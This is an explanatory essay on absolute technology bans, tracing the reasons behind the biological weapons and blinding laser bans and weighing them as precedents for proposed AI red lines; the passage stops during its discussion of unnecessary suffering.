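# Absolute technology bans, the reasons given for them, and their use as precedents for AI red lines

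## What is an absolute technology ban, and what reasons can support one?

An absolute technology ban forbids a whole kind of technology, or a whole kind of use, without allowing case-by-case permission. Treaties impose such bans on biological weapons and permanently blinding lasers. Many countries also ban human reproductive cloning (creating a child who is a near-exact genetic copy of an existing or dead person) and heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change). Such bans are unusual. Governments regulate most dangerous technologies, including explosives, medicines and nuclear reactors, through licences, inspections and technical standards, which allow useful applications.

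Interest in these bans has grown because people now propose similar rules for artificial intelligence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to prohibit AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". Its organisers cite the treaties on biological and chemical weapons and the UN declaration on cloning as evidence that governments can impose such prohibitions. The strength of that evidence depends partly on why governments adopted the older bans and whether similar reasons apply to AI.

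### Bans, licences, moratoria and safety standards

An absolute ban forbids a technology, with no approvals and no condition that would end the ban. Under a licensing rule, a regulator reviews each application and approves some of them. Under a safety standard, anyone who meets the stated requirements may go ahead without applying. A moratorium forbids everything until a set date or until a stated condition is met.

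Proposals for heritable genome editing have taken several of these forms. In 2015 the committee behind the first international summit on the subject in effect backed a moratorium when it opposed any clinical use until researchers had settled the safety questions and a consensus had formed, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Later expert reports, summarised in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, leaned toward licensing, which would allow some uses once set conditions were met. Australia, by contrast, prohibits the practice by statute, as *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* notes.

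An absolute ban allows no exceptions, but a state may still be free to leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement, though several let a single party leave. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has unlimited duration, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke's proposal for AI is a moratorium that would cap training compute for five years while a new organisation works out when to relax the cap.

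The wording of a rule can hide these differences. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as one example a ban on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. This is an absolute ban on a narrow class of weapons, since nobody can apply for an exemption. Another of its examples, a ban on AI systems replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation, is closer to a licence, because somebody can authorise the replication. The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are a safety standard, because they concern risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

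Bans also differ in how much they cover. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage they restrict. Some keep states from getting the underlying technology. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but not the underlying technology. Other agreements only cap the number of weapons, or only restrict their use in war. The protocol on blinding lasers covers use and transfer but not laser research. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further and restrict research itself, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities. A ban on research stops a lot of harmless work, so its defenders need stronger reasons. A ban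 on use alone stops less of that work, but it leaves states with stocks they could quickly use in a war.

### Four kinds of reason

People defend absolute bans on four kinds of ground, often on several at once.

- A harm-based reason depends on the probability and size of bad effects: a germ made as a weapon could escape and start an epidemic.
- An intrinsic reason calls the act wrong in itself, whatever its effects: blinding a soldier for life is cruel even if it shortens the battle.
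- A line-holding reason supports banning a whole class because limits set case by case would be misjudged or would slip: clinics that may edit embryos against one fatal disease will drift toward editing for height.
- A strategic reason is one of self-interest: generals give up a weapon that they would hardly ever want, provided the enemy gives it up too.

Intrinsic reasons belong to deontology, the family of moral theories in which some choices are forbidden however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. On the familiar deontological view, the surgeon may not do so, even to prevent other surgeons from committing several such killings. By the same reasoning, a state with an intrinsic objection to a weapon could not use it in reprisal,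 even if one reprisal would stop an enemy from using it ten times. A purely strategic objection would not rule out that reprisal.

In law, intrinsic reasons often appear as appeals to human dignity. Dignity here means the worth that every person has simply by being human, which others must respect and may not trade for some advantage. Someone who opposes cloning on this ground might argue that making a child as a copy treats the child as a product, even if the child is healthy and glad to be alive. Lawmakers seldom define dignity more precisely, which probably makes it easier to agree on but harder to apply.

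Line-holding reasons do concern effects, but they are based on the weakness of human judgement. The law professor Eugene Volokh describes one way a middle position can fail in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. The rule may take too much effort to apply, or officials may make too many errors in applying it. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the justices found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. There are many other mechanisms, as Volokh stresses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, and several have little to do with gradual changes in moral attitudes.

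*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a thought experiment to show how small steps can lead to disaster without any single bad decision. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more murderous, and he finds that acceptable. The slightly more murderous Gandhi finds another small step acceptable, and so on until he is killing everyone in sight. He can protect himself by choosing a line in advance, even an arbitrary one, and refusing to cross it. Zero is the easiest line to see. Scharre and Lamberth similarly observe that in war, simple prohibitions like "no gas" have worked better than vaguer limits because each side knows what to expect of the other.

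The obvious objection, the first of three in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, is that people can refuse to make the later decision if it is bad. A defender of the ban has to explain who will fail to refuse, and why. For example, the regulator may depend on the industry by then, or each approval may make the next look ordinary. These are factual claims and can be false. Without such a claim, keeping the rule when an exception would do better looks like what philosophers call rule-worship.

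States can also support a ban for strategic reasons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that they lost little by giving up chemical and biological weapons, which are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. Scharre and Lamberth rate military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control. They add that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies during a war. Strategic reasons last only as long as the facts behind them, so a more usable version of the weapon, or a rival who cannot retaliate, would weaken them.

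### The removal test

Defenders of a ban tend to offer several reasons together. One way to find out which reason matters most to them is the removal test, which means asking whether they would keep the ban if someone showed that the feared harm was absent.

Asking whether a defender would keep a ban if the facts changed helps identify their reason for it. If cloning became as safe for mother and child as ordinary conception, a defender who would then lift the ban had a harm-based reason. One who would keep it has some other reason, and further suppositions can narrow it down. A line-holding reason disappears if the regulator never errs and never gives ground. A strategic reason for banning a weapon disappears if the weapon becomes decisive in battle and rivals are keeping theirs. An intrinsic reason survives all of these changes. The 2015 genome editing committee gave a mixed answer in advance,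 since it asked for both safety and consensus, and laboratory results cannot supply the second.

The test is weak because it relies on what people say they would do in a hypothetical world, and they can be mistaken or insincere. Some will respond by finding a new harm. If a ban's defender does this every time evidence rules out the previous harm, their real reason may well be intrinsic, and they cite harms to persuade people who do not share it.

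### Why expected harm rarely justifies a total ban

Harm-based reasons look like the natural support for a ban, but on their own they seldom justify one without exceptions. An invented example shows why. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications to use some technology. Ten of them would do harm, and each of the other 90 would bring a benefit of 1. The regulator is good but fallible, wrongly passing 5% of the harmful applications and wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. On average 85.5 beneficial projects go ahead (90 × 0.95), along with 0.5 harmful ones (10 × 0.05). If each harmful project does damage H, the value of licensing is

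85.5 − 0.5H

A total ban yields 0, so it beats licensing only when H is above 171, meaning that one bad case does more harm than 171 good cases do good. Allowing everything yields 90 − 10H, which beats licensing only when H is below about 0.47. Between those values, licensing is the best of the three options.

The break-even figure of 171 depends heavily on the regulator's miss rate. It falls to about 43 if the miss rate is 20%, and to about 17 if it is 50%. Line-holding reasons amount to a prediction that the miss rate will climb. Strategic reasons concern the benefits instead. If each good use is worth only 0.1, the original regulator's break-even point also drops to about 17. However, the comparison favors the ban by assuming that everyone obeys it. If an average of 0.5 harmful projects per hundred went ahead in secret under the ban, and none did under licensing, the ban would do worse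 than licensing at every value of H.

Some people would say that harms like a pandemic or human extinction can't be given a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) interprets the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as claims that certain risks are categorically intolerable, so governments must prohibit them instead of managing them. If H in the formula is limitless, licensing is worse than a perfectly obeyed ban whenever the miss rate is above zero. But by the same reasoning, the slightest chance of a limitless harm would rule out almost any activity, and a ban with any leaks would also face a limitless loss. The benefits might also have no obvious limit, since a forbidden line of medical research might have prevented a pandemic, and then the formula gives no answer.

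Irreversible harm also weakens the case for licensing, which rests partly on regulators learning from their mistakes. If regulators review ten harmful applications with a 5% chance of missing each one, and their errors are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is about 40%. Over five such rounds, it is about 92%. When nobody can undo the first failure, these odds matter more than the average result over many cases. Still, irreversibility is mostly an argument for waiting. A government can lift a ban later but cannot recall a released organism, so a moratorium leaves it free to permit or ban the technology while research continues. An argument for an absolute ban must add that further learning would never help enough to justify lifting it.

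If nobody knows whether the regulator misses 1% or 50% of harmful projects, the break-even harm per case could be either 855 or about 17, and a harm of 100 lies between them. A government that guards against the worst case will choose the ban. One that goes by averages will choose licensing if it puts the chance of the 50% miss rate below roughly 15%. Any reason for the ban here is still based on harm, and a good study of the regulator's record could overturn it.

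An intrinsic reason does not enter this sum. If the wrong done in each approved case counted as, say, 20 units of harm, a benefit of 21 units would justify the act, but the defender holds that benefits cannot justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that a norm can strip other considerations of the force they would normally have as reasons. Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Absolutists keep to the prohibition even if disaster follows. Threshold deontologists let consequences override it once they become dire enough, but struggle to explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. So even a sincere intrinsic reason may leave room for an exception in a catastrophe.

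### The written, the public and the deciding reason

It is often hard to establish which reason a particular ban rests on, because the reason written in the law, the reason given to the public and the reason that persuaded the people with the power to adopt or block the ban can differ. The first appears in the preamble or the articles, and the second in speeches, campaign leaflets and parliamentary debates. Evidence for the third comes from internal memoranda, timing, and what negotiators refused to concede. For example, a government could sign a text that condemns a weapon as cruel and tell voters that the weapon endangers them, but have agreed to the ban because its generals had no use for the weapon.

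In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that states and others delayed or abandoned, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and finds that the deciding reasons are hard to recover. In some cases people doubted that the technology would work or thought it too expensive. In others the cause seems to have been political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. Only in a few did restraint appear to come from concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Maas also warns that, in hindsight, observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that the state would have raced for it if it had been. His warning is a reason to be less cynical about official reasons, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

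States can also support the same ban for different reasons. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, separates agreement on an action from agreement on its justification, and argues that which of these states reach affects how clear and strong a norm becomes. Stimmer calls agreement on the action without agreement on the justification "norm neglect". If some governments support a ban because it is humane and others because it is convenient, all of them may sign it, but the second group's support would probably weaken once the ban stops being convenient.

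### How bans erode, and how to tell that one has held

A ban can erode, or weaken, in five ways. The most obvious is violation, in which a party breaks the rule while still bound by it. Boris Yeltsin's admission about biological weapons, which Finke cites, is an example. A party can also withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Lawmakers can add exceptions, which may turn an absolute ban into a licensing system without anyone announcing the change. Officials can interpret the same text more narrowly, as the Bush administration tried to do with the prohibition of torture. Stimmer classes that case as a rejected reinterpretation. Lastly, those with the authority to make the rule can repeal it.

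Some challenges damage a ban more than others. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is only about how to apply them, as long as that dispute does not become permanent. If this is right, a government that secretly violates a ban and denies it may weaken the ban less than one that complies while arguing that the ban is a mistake. Counting violations would then be a poor measure of a ban's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* explains that scholars consider legal status and how far states agree on the norm, as well as compliance.

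Perfect compliance can be misleading too. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who supported cuts to music spending. The orchestras in her district now rehearse 75% less, but she counts about as many mistakes at their concerts as in a rival district that made no cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. Her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise prefer to sign treaties they can keep. A treaty should therefore be judged by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call its depth. In their model of a tariff agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a 5% tariff cut, but even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

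A ban has held if someone could have built or used the forbidden technology and had something to gain from it, but refrained at least partly because of the ban. Absence of use alone doesn't show this, because it may be that nobody wanted the technology. Temptation usually leaves traces, such as a proposal that officials considered and rejected, or a programme that they cancelled after spending money on it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports on a search for cases where people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back or hesitated. The case studies include geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Violations are also evidence of temptation. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even very successful agreements, including the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, have had violators. A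 few violations, when many other capable states refrained, can be better evidence that a ban works than a perfect record on a weapon that no army wanted.

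## Why were biological weapons banned outright?

Biological weapons deliberately spread disease using living organisms or the poisons (toxins) that organisms make. States first banned their use in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a short treaty mainly about poison gas. Its preamble states that world opinion had condemned gas. A single clause, proposed by Poland, extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", but the Protocol gives no separate reason for the extension.

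The clause still let states develop and stockpile germ weapons, and many joined only on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so the Protocol amounted to a promise not to strike first. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and later built a biological arsenal, as did the Soviet Union. The ban on having such weapons at all owes much to a decision that President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969. The US government has since declassified many of the papers behind that decision, so readers can compare the reason Nixon gave the public with the reasons his officials gave one another.

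### The review of 1969

In April 1969, Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM-59), issued on 28 May, ordered agencies to examine the foreign threat, the usefulness of the weapons and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol.

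Before the review was over, the president's science advisers separately recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, gave some of the reasoning at a National Security Council meeting on 18 November (minutes reprinted in Mauroni, 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). He said that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation would take about two more. He added that nobody knew how the disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic.

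The council's staff had reached much the same view in October. The Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* describes biological agents as "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". The staff saw no clearly defined military use for lethal agents and thought they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They also judged that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political harm, with no military advantage to offset it.

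Officials from several agencies then set out the arguments on each side in an options paper of 10 November 1969, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*. In favor of keeping lethal germs, they listed deterrence, the years it would take to rebuild the capability, and the low cost of a hedge against surprises. The biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, compared with $172 million in proposed spending on chemical warfare. Against keeping them, the officials wrote that the area affected was hard to control, that the United States did not seem to need germs to deter a germ attack, and that having them limited its options in arms control. The point about control was disputed, and according to a footnote, tests had shown that the weapons were controllable in anything short of a strategic attack.

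Germs meant to sicken people without killing them were a harder case. The officials listed as an advantage that such weapons might sometimes be more humane than conventional ones. They also warned that most countries would consider first use illegal, and that in wartime an enemy might not clearly distinguish a disabling disease from a lethal one. The second warning is a line-holding reason because it concerns a distinction that might not hold in practice. The options paper treats humaneness as a reason to keep some biological weapons, and none of its objections to lethal or disabling germs is that infecting people is wrong in itself.

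By the eve of the council meeting, every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, opened by arguing that the weapons should be kept because they were cheap, having no response to an attack would be a catastrophe, and nobody could verify what the enemy had. After DuBridge questioned the weapons' value for retaliation, Wheeler said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal defensive research programme. The chiefs had dropped their dissent by the end of the meeting, which lasted less than two hours.

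Laird also wanted to give up biological weapons because doing so would make it easier to defend chemical weapons, which the armed forces actually wanted and he considered necessary for deterrence. He told the council that people who opposed biological warfare tended to turn against chemical warfare too. The first item in Nixon's classified order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare".

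The order renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and confined the programme to defensive research. It allowed research into offensive uses when needed to work out a defense. Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) show that on 30 October a review group had already sent the paper back to its drafters and told them to clarify the difference between offensive and defensive research.

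### Did moral revulsion decide it?

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) gave the public a harm-based reason. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. His moral language in the same speech was about chemical weapons, whose use he called "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". He promised only not to use chemical weapons first, and his classified order kept a stock of them for retaliation.

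Nixon's decision was close to a real-life version of the removal test. He was choosing between two kinds of weapon that much of the public found repellent, and he kept the one his generals valued and gave up the one they hardly wanted. The minutes suggest he saw the choice as a military and political calculation rather than a moral issue. He told the council that public relations were very important and asked for a statement that would show the right leadership while keeping national security in mind. An aide's diary, which Wampler cites, records Nixon boasting that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this and that it would give the liberals on Nixon's staff something to think about.

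Laird is the official most likely to have been moved by moral feeling, but the evidence is ambiguous. On 17 November he telephoned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to complain about the options paper. According to a record of the call that Mauroni reprints, Laird said the paper had completely overlooked "the public affairs part", and that nobody could support biological warfare. He may have meant that it was morally indefensible, or that no politician could defend it in public. At the meeting the next day he asked for a plan to handle Congress and public relations, which fits the second meaning better.

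The public's revulsion mattered even if Nixon did not share it. The review was the first of its kind in more than 15 years. It came after international criticism of the use of tear gas in Vietnam and a series of accidents from early 1968 that, according to the options paper, sharpened public hostility at home and abroad. Revulsion was also part of what the staff meant by "political costs". It probably explains why the government reconsidered its policy in 1969. But because both biological and chemical weapons were unpopular, it does not explain why the government gave up only the biological ones. The most likely reason is the difference in military value.

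The United States judged biological weapons to be of low value partly because of its own position. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had come to fruition, so the weapons may have been more useful than officials said. But the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from germ weapons, and it had a good deal to lose if they spread, because almost any industrial country could make them cheaply. The options paper similarly notes that, once the United States had given up lethal germs, it would benefit from getting others to promise the same.

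### The toxin decision of 1970

Nixon's announcement left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins come from living things, but they are chemicals and cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so what he had said about epidemics did not apply to them. For this reason, DuBridge and Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought toxins should count as chemical weapons. Guhin recommended deciding whether to keep them based on how useful they were.

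By that standard most of them were of little use. According to Guhin's memorandum, the Joint Chiefs considered only one toxin in stock, a disabling one, worth further research. They still wanted the option of developing and stockpiling toxins, whether made from bacteria or by chemical synthesis. Laird's department favored a compromise that would allow research into synthetic production, which was not yet technically possible. Nixon rejected both positions. On 20 February 1970 he renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made and even for retaliation, and limited future military work to defensive research.

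Fear of epidemics cannot account for this decision, and neither can disgust at poisoning people, because the United States kept its nerve gas. Low military value made toxins easy to give up, but it doesn't explain why Nixon refused even the compromise. The most plausible explanation for where he drew the line is credibility. Making toxins from bacteria would have looked to outsiders much like making germ weapons, and under the compromise they would have had to trust Washington's account of how a given poison had been made. DuBridge had already urged the White House to publicise the destruction of American stocks so that the world would go on believing in the new policy. The *New York Times* had also reported that agencies were arguing over how to classify toxins, and a Defense Department paper listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological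 Weapons Convention* responds to that report.

### Iklé's three reasons and the treaty's own

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The US Senate held its hearing on ratification only in 1974. Iklé (1974), in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, admitted to the senators that it would be difficult to verify compliance in closed societies. He gave three reasons for joining anyway:

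- The military usefulness of the weapons was "dubious at best", because their effects were unpredictable and there was no military experience of them.
- They were "particularly repugnant from a moral point of view".
- Wide membership could discourage a secret arms race in a field of science that would otherwise stay open to international cooperation.

The claim about experience was too strong, since Japan's army had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War. But Iklé relied more on the argument about usefulness than on the other two. He reasoned that verification mattered less because the treaty took away no option of practical use to the armed forces. He drew no such conclusion from the moral objection. By his logic, a treaty banning an equally repugnant but highly useful weapon would have needed much better verification.

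Iklé warned the senators not to treat the Convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for agreements where "these special conditions" did not apply. The 1969 options paper had already listed the same danger as an argument against the British draft: if the United States accepted one unverifiable treaty, it would find it harder to refuse others.

The Convention's preamble describes chemical and biological weapons as dangerous weapons of mass destruction, a reason based on harm. It also says that using germs or toxins as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", the phrase Nixon had used about chemical weapons. Of Iklé's three reasons, only the moral one appears in the preamble, and the Convention does not mention doubtful military value anywhere. The preamble also calls the agreement a possible first step toward a ban on chemical weapons, so its drafters hoped to set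 a precedent for banning weapons, though not for doing without inspections.

In Article I, the parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording, known as the general-purpose criterion, bans agents by their purpose rather than by a list, so it covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or designed. It also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which extends Nixon's 1970 decision to every party. The words "never in any circumstances" also rule out retaliation, as an intrinsic reason for the ban would.

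The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot easily tell what a laboratory's work is for. A laboratory that makes vaccines can have much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Neither Britain's draft nor the Convention tried to specify how much production or testing was consistent with defense. The Convention also created no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto.

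### Violations and the missing inspectors

The Soviet Union broke the treaty even though it was one of the three governments responsible for administering it. After signing, it expanded a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's sites, but the agreement collapsed within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main Russian military laboratories.

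This record counts against Iklé's first and third reasons. The Soviet leadership evidently did not regard the weapons as useless, and the treaty did not prevent a secret military effort. American conduct may have encouraged Soviet suspicions. Wampler writes that the CIA defied Nixon's order by keeping a small store of germs and toxins, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. Wampler also writes that some Soviets came to believe the American programme had never ended, partly because research into offensive uses was still allowed for defensive purposes.

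A treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, helps explain the contrast between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Convention was shallow for the United States. Iklé could tell the Senate that the country had already destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. The Convention would have been deep for the Soviet Union, which cheated. American restraint is therefore good evidence that Washington thought it could do without the weapons, but weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone.

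Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. In between, it built biological weapons, which it then hid from UN inspectors whose powers went far beyond anything in the treaty. It admitted to an offensive programme only in 1995, after inspectors had found imports that civilian use could not explain. Both sides of the debate on verification can use this case, because four years of intrusive inspections failed to produce a full account, but Iraq might never have admitted to the programme without them.

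Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Convention. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, doubting that anyone could verify compliance and fearing that inspections would expose defensive research and confidential business information. The concern about defensive research had some basis. Two months later the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects, including a plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax, which some officials worried might violate the Convention. Inspectors would have had to judge whether such work was defensive, and without inspections other states have even less information for making that judgment.

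The United States and Russia still accuse each other of work on biological weapons, and no independent body has the standing authority to investigate either government's charges. In recent annual reports, the US State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies it and accuses the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. In 2022 Russia took that accusation to the Security Council, which voted down its request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

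Still, the states making accusations and the states denying them all accept the ban. No government now claims a right to have biological weapons, and the Soviet Union concealed its programme instead of arguing that the ban was wrong. The research on norm disputes described earlier suggests that norms weaken mainly when states dispute their core claims. If so, this norm is stronger than its compliance record would suggest. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the current talks, credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That seems reasonable, but the weapons' limited appeal to most armies probably played a part too, and the two effects are hard to separate.

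### The talks of December 2026

The Convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. According to the United Nations (2026), the group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus, so a single country can block its report. By August 2026, after more than 50 days of meetings, delegates had agreed on 90.6% of the draft text, but this agreement lapses unless they agree on the whole text. The chair had also put aside some of the hardest subjects, including how far the bodies that the report would create should have to decide by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the wording on legally binding verification.

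The tenth session, the last before the group reports to a review conference in 2027, opened in Geneva on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. In August the chair had cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature, and said that governments' ability to prevent misuse could fall behind. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover risks that AI makes possible.

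The treaty's wording needs no change, because the general-purpose criterion already applies to organisms designed with AI. But AI could weaken one of the reasons for the ban. Iklé could accept a treaty without inspectors because the effects of germ weapons were unpredictable. If AI made those effects easier to predict, the weapons would become more tempting and verification would matter more, though the moral objection would stay the same.

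The draft report would create a scientific advisory body to follow such developments. In August some delegations wanted member states to consider the body's findings every year, while others wanted to leave them to the review conferences, held every five years. On the slower schedule, member states would not consider a warning about AI issued just after the 2027 conference until 2032.

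## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were used?

A blinding laser weapon aims a beam at people's eyes to destroy their sight. States banned the use and transfer of such weapons in October 1995 by adding Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for it, said that day that this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before it was used in battle. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reprints the statement. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now cite this preemptive ban as a model.

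The ICRC's claim needs some qualification. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes two cases from the 1980s. Britain fitted its warships with a laser early in the decade that reportedly disturbed the sight of attacking pilots during the Falklands War. US military medical intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and possible that Iraq had deliberately aimed some of them at troops. But as far as Human Rights Watch knew, no army had yet fielded purpose-built blinding weapons in significant numbers.

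### From the proposal of 1986 to the expert meetings

Armies began using lasers to measure distances in the 1960s, and later to guide bombs. A beam too weak to burn skin can still destroy the retina, because the eye focuses it onto a tiny spot, making it about 100,000 times more intense.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The successful effort began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed this, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to governments to take care when developing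 new weapons.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Specialists in lasers and eye medicine studied what the beams would do, and military doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other battle injuries. At the last meeting, 37 government officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding soldiers with lasers, but most wanted a specific rule and suggested adding it to the CCW.

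### Is it better to be blinded than killed?

The ICRC had to compare blindness with other injuries because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead, and that blindness is no worse than other war wounds. The first argument assumes that a soldier blinded by a laser would otherwise have died, but battle statistics suggest that he probably would not have. Human Rights Watch cites studies of particular wars in which 60% of casualties recovered completely and one in ten was permanently incapacitated. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), a law review article by a consultant to the same group, conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of casualties.

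A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that ordinary fire hits 100 soldiers, killing 25 and permanently disabling 10, and that a laser used instead would blind all 100. Count each death as 1 and each permanent disability, including blindness, as b. The laser does more lasting harm when

100b > 25 + 10b

which means when b is above about 0.28. Someone could think death three times as bad as blindness and still conclude that the laser is worse. But if the laser permanently blinds only half of the soldiers it hits, the break-even point rises to about 0.63, and the same person should prefer the laser. The case against the weapon therefore depended on how reliably it blinds as well as on how often bullets kill.

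The experts thought a laser weapon would blind very reliably. A strong beam burns the retina or makes the eye bleed internally, and doctors had no treatment for serious damage to the central retina. According to the ICRC's question-and-answer document *Blinding laser weapons*, surgeons could sometimes help when the beam had hit only the edge of the retina, but only if they operated within about 48 hours in a sterile theatre. Goggles block only wavelengths known in advance, and a laser can fire at several wavelengths at once.

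The calculation also assumes that lasers would replace rifles, whereas the ICRC expected armies to use both. A soldier firing a laser cannot see from a distance whether he has blinded anyone, so he would probably fire his rifle as well, and a newly blinded enemy is an easy target. If so, lasers would rarely blind soldiers instead of killing them, and would add blindness to the existing deaths or even increase their number.

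The experts also described the severe depression and loss of independence that sudden blindness causes, and noted that sight had no artificial replacement. One military psychiatrist called eye injury the most dreaded injury on the battlefield. The experts predicted that a silent, invisible beam would cause stress even among soldiers it never hit, though no army had yet fought under such a threat on any scale.

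### What counts as unnecessary suffering

The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries beyond what the weapon's military purpose requires. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, gives the reasoning. It states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this. Weapons that uselessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, exceed that aim and are therefore inhumane.

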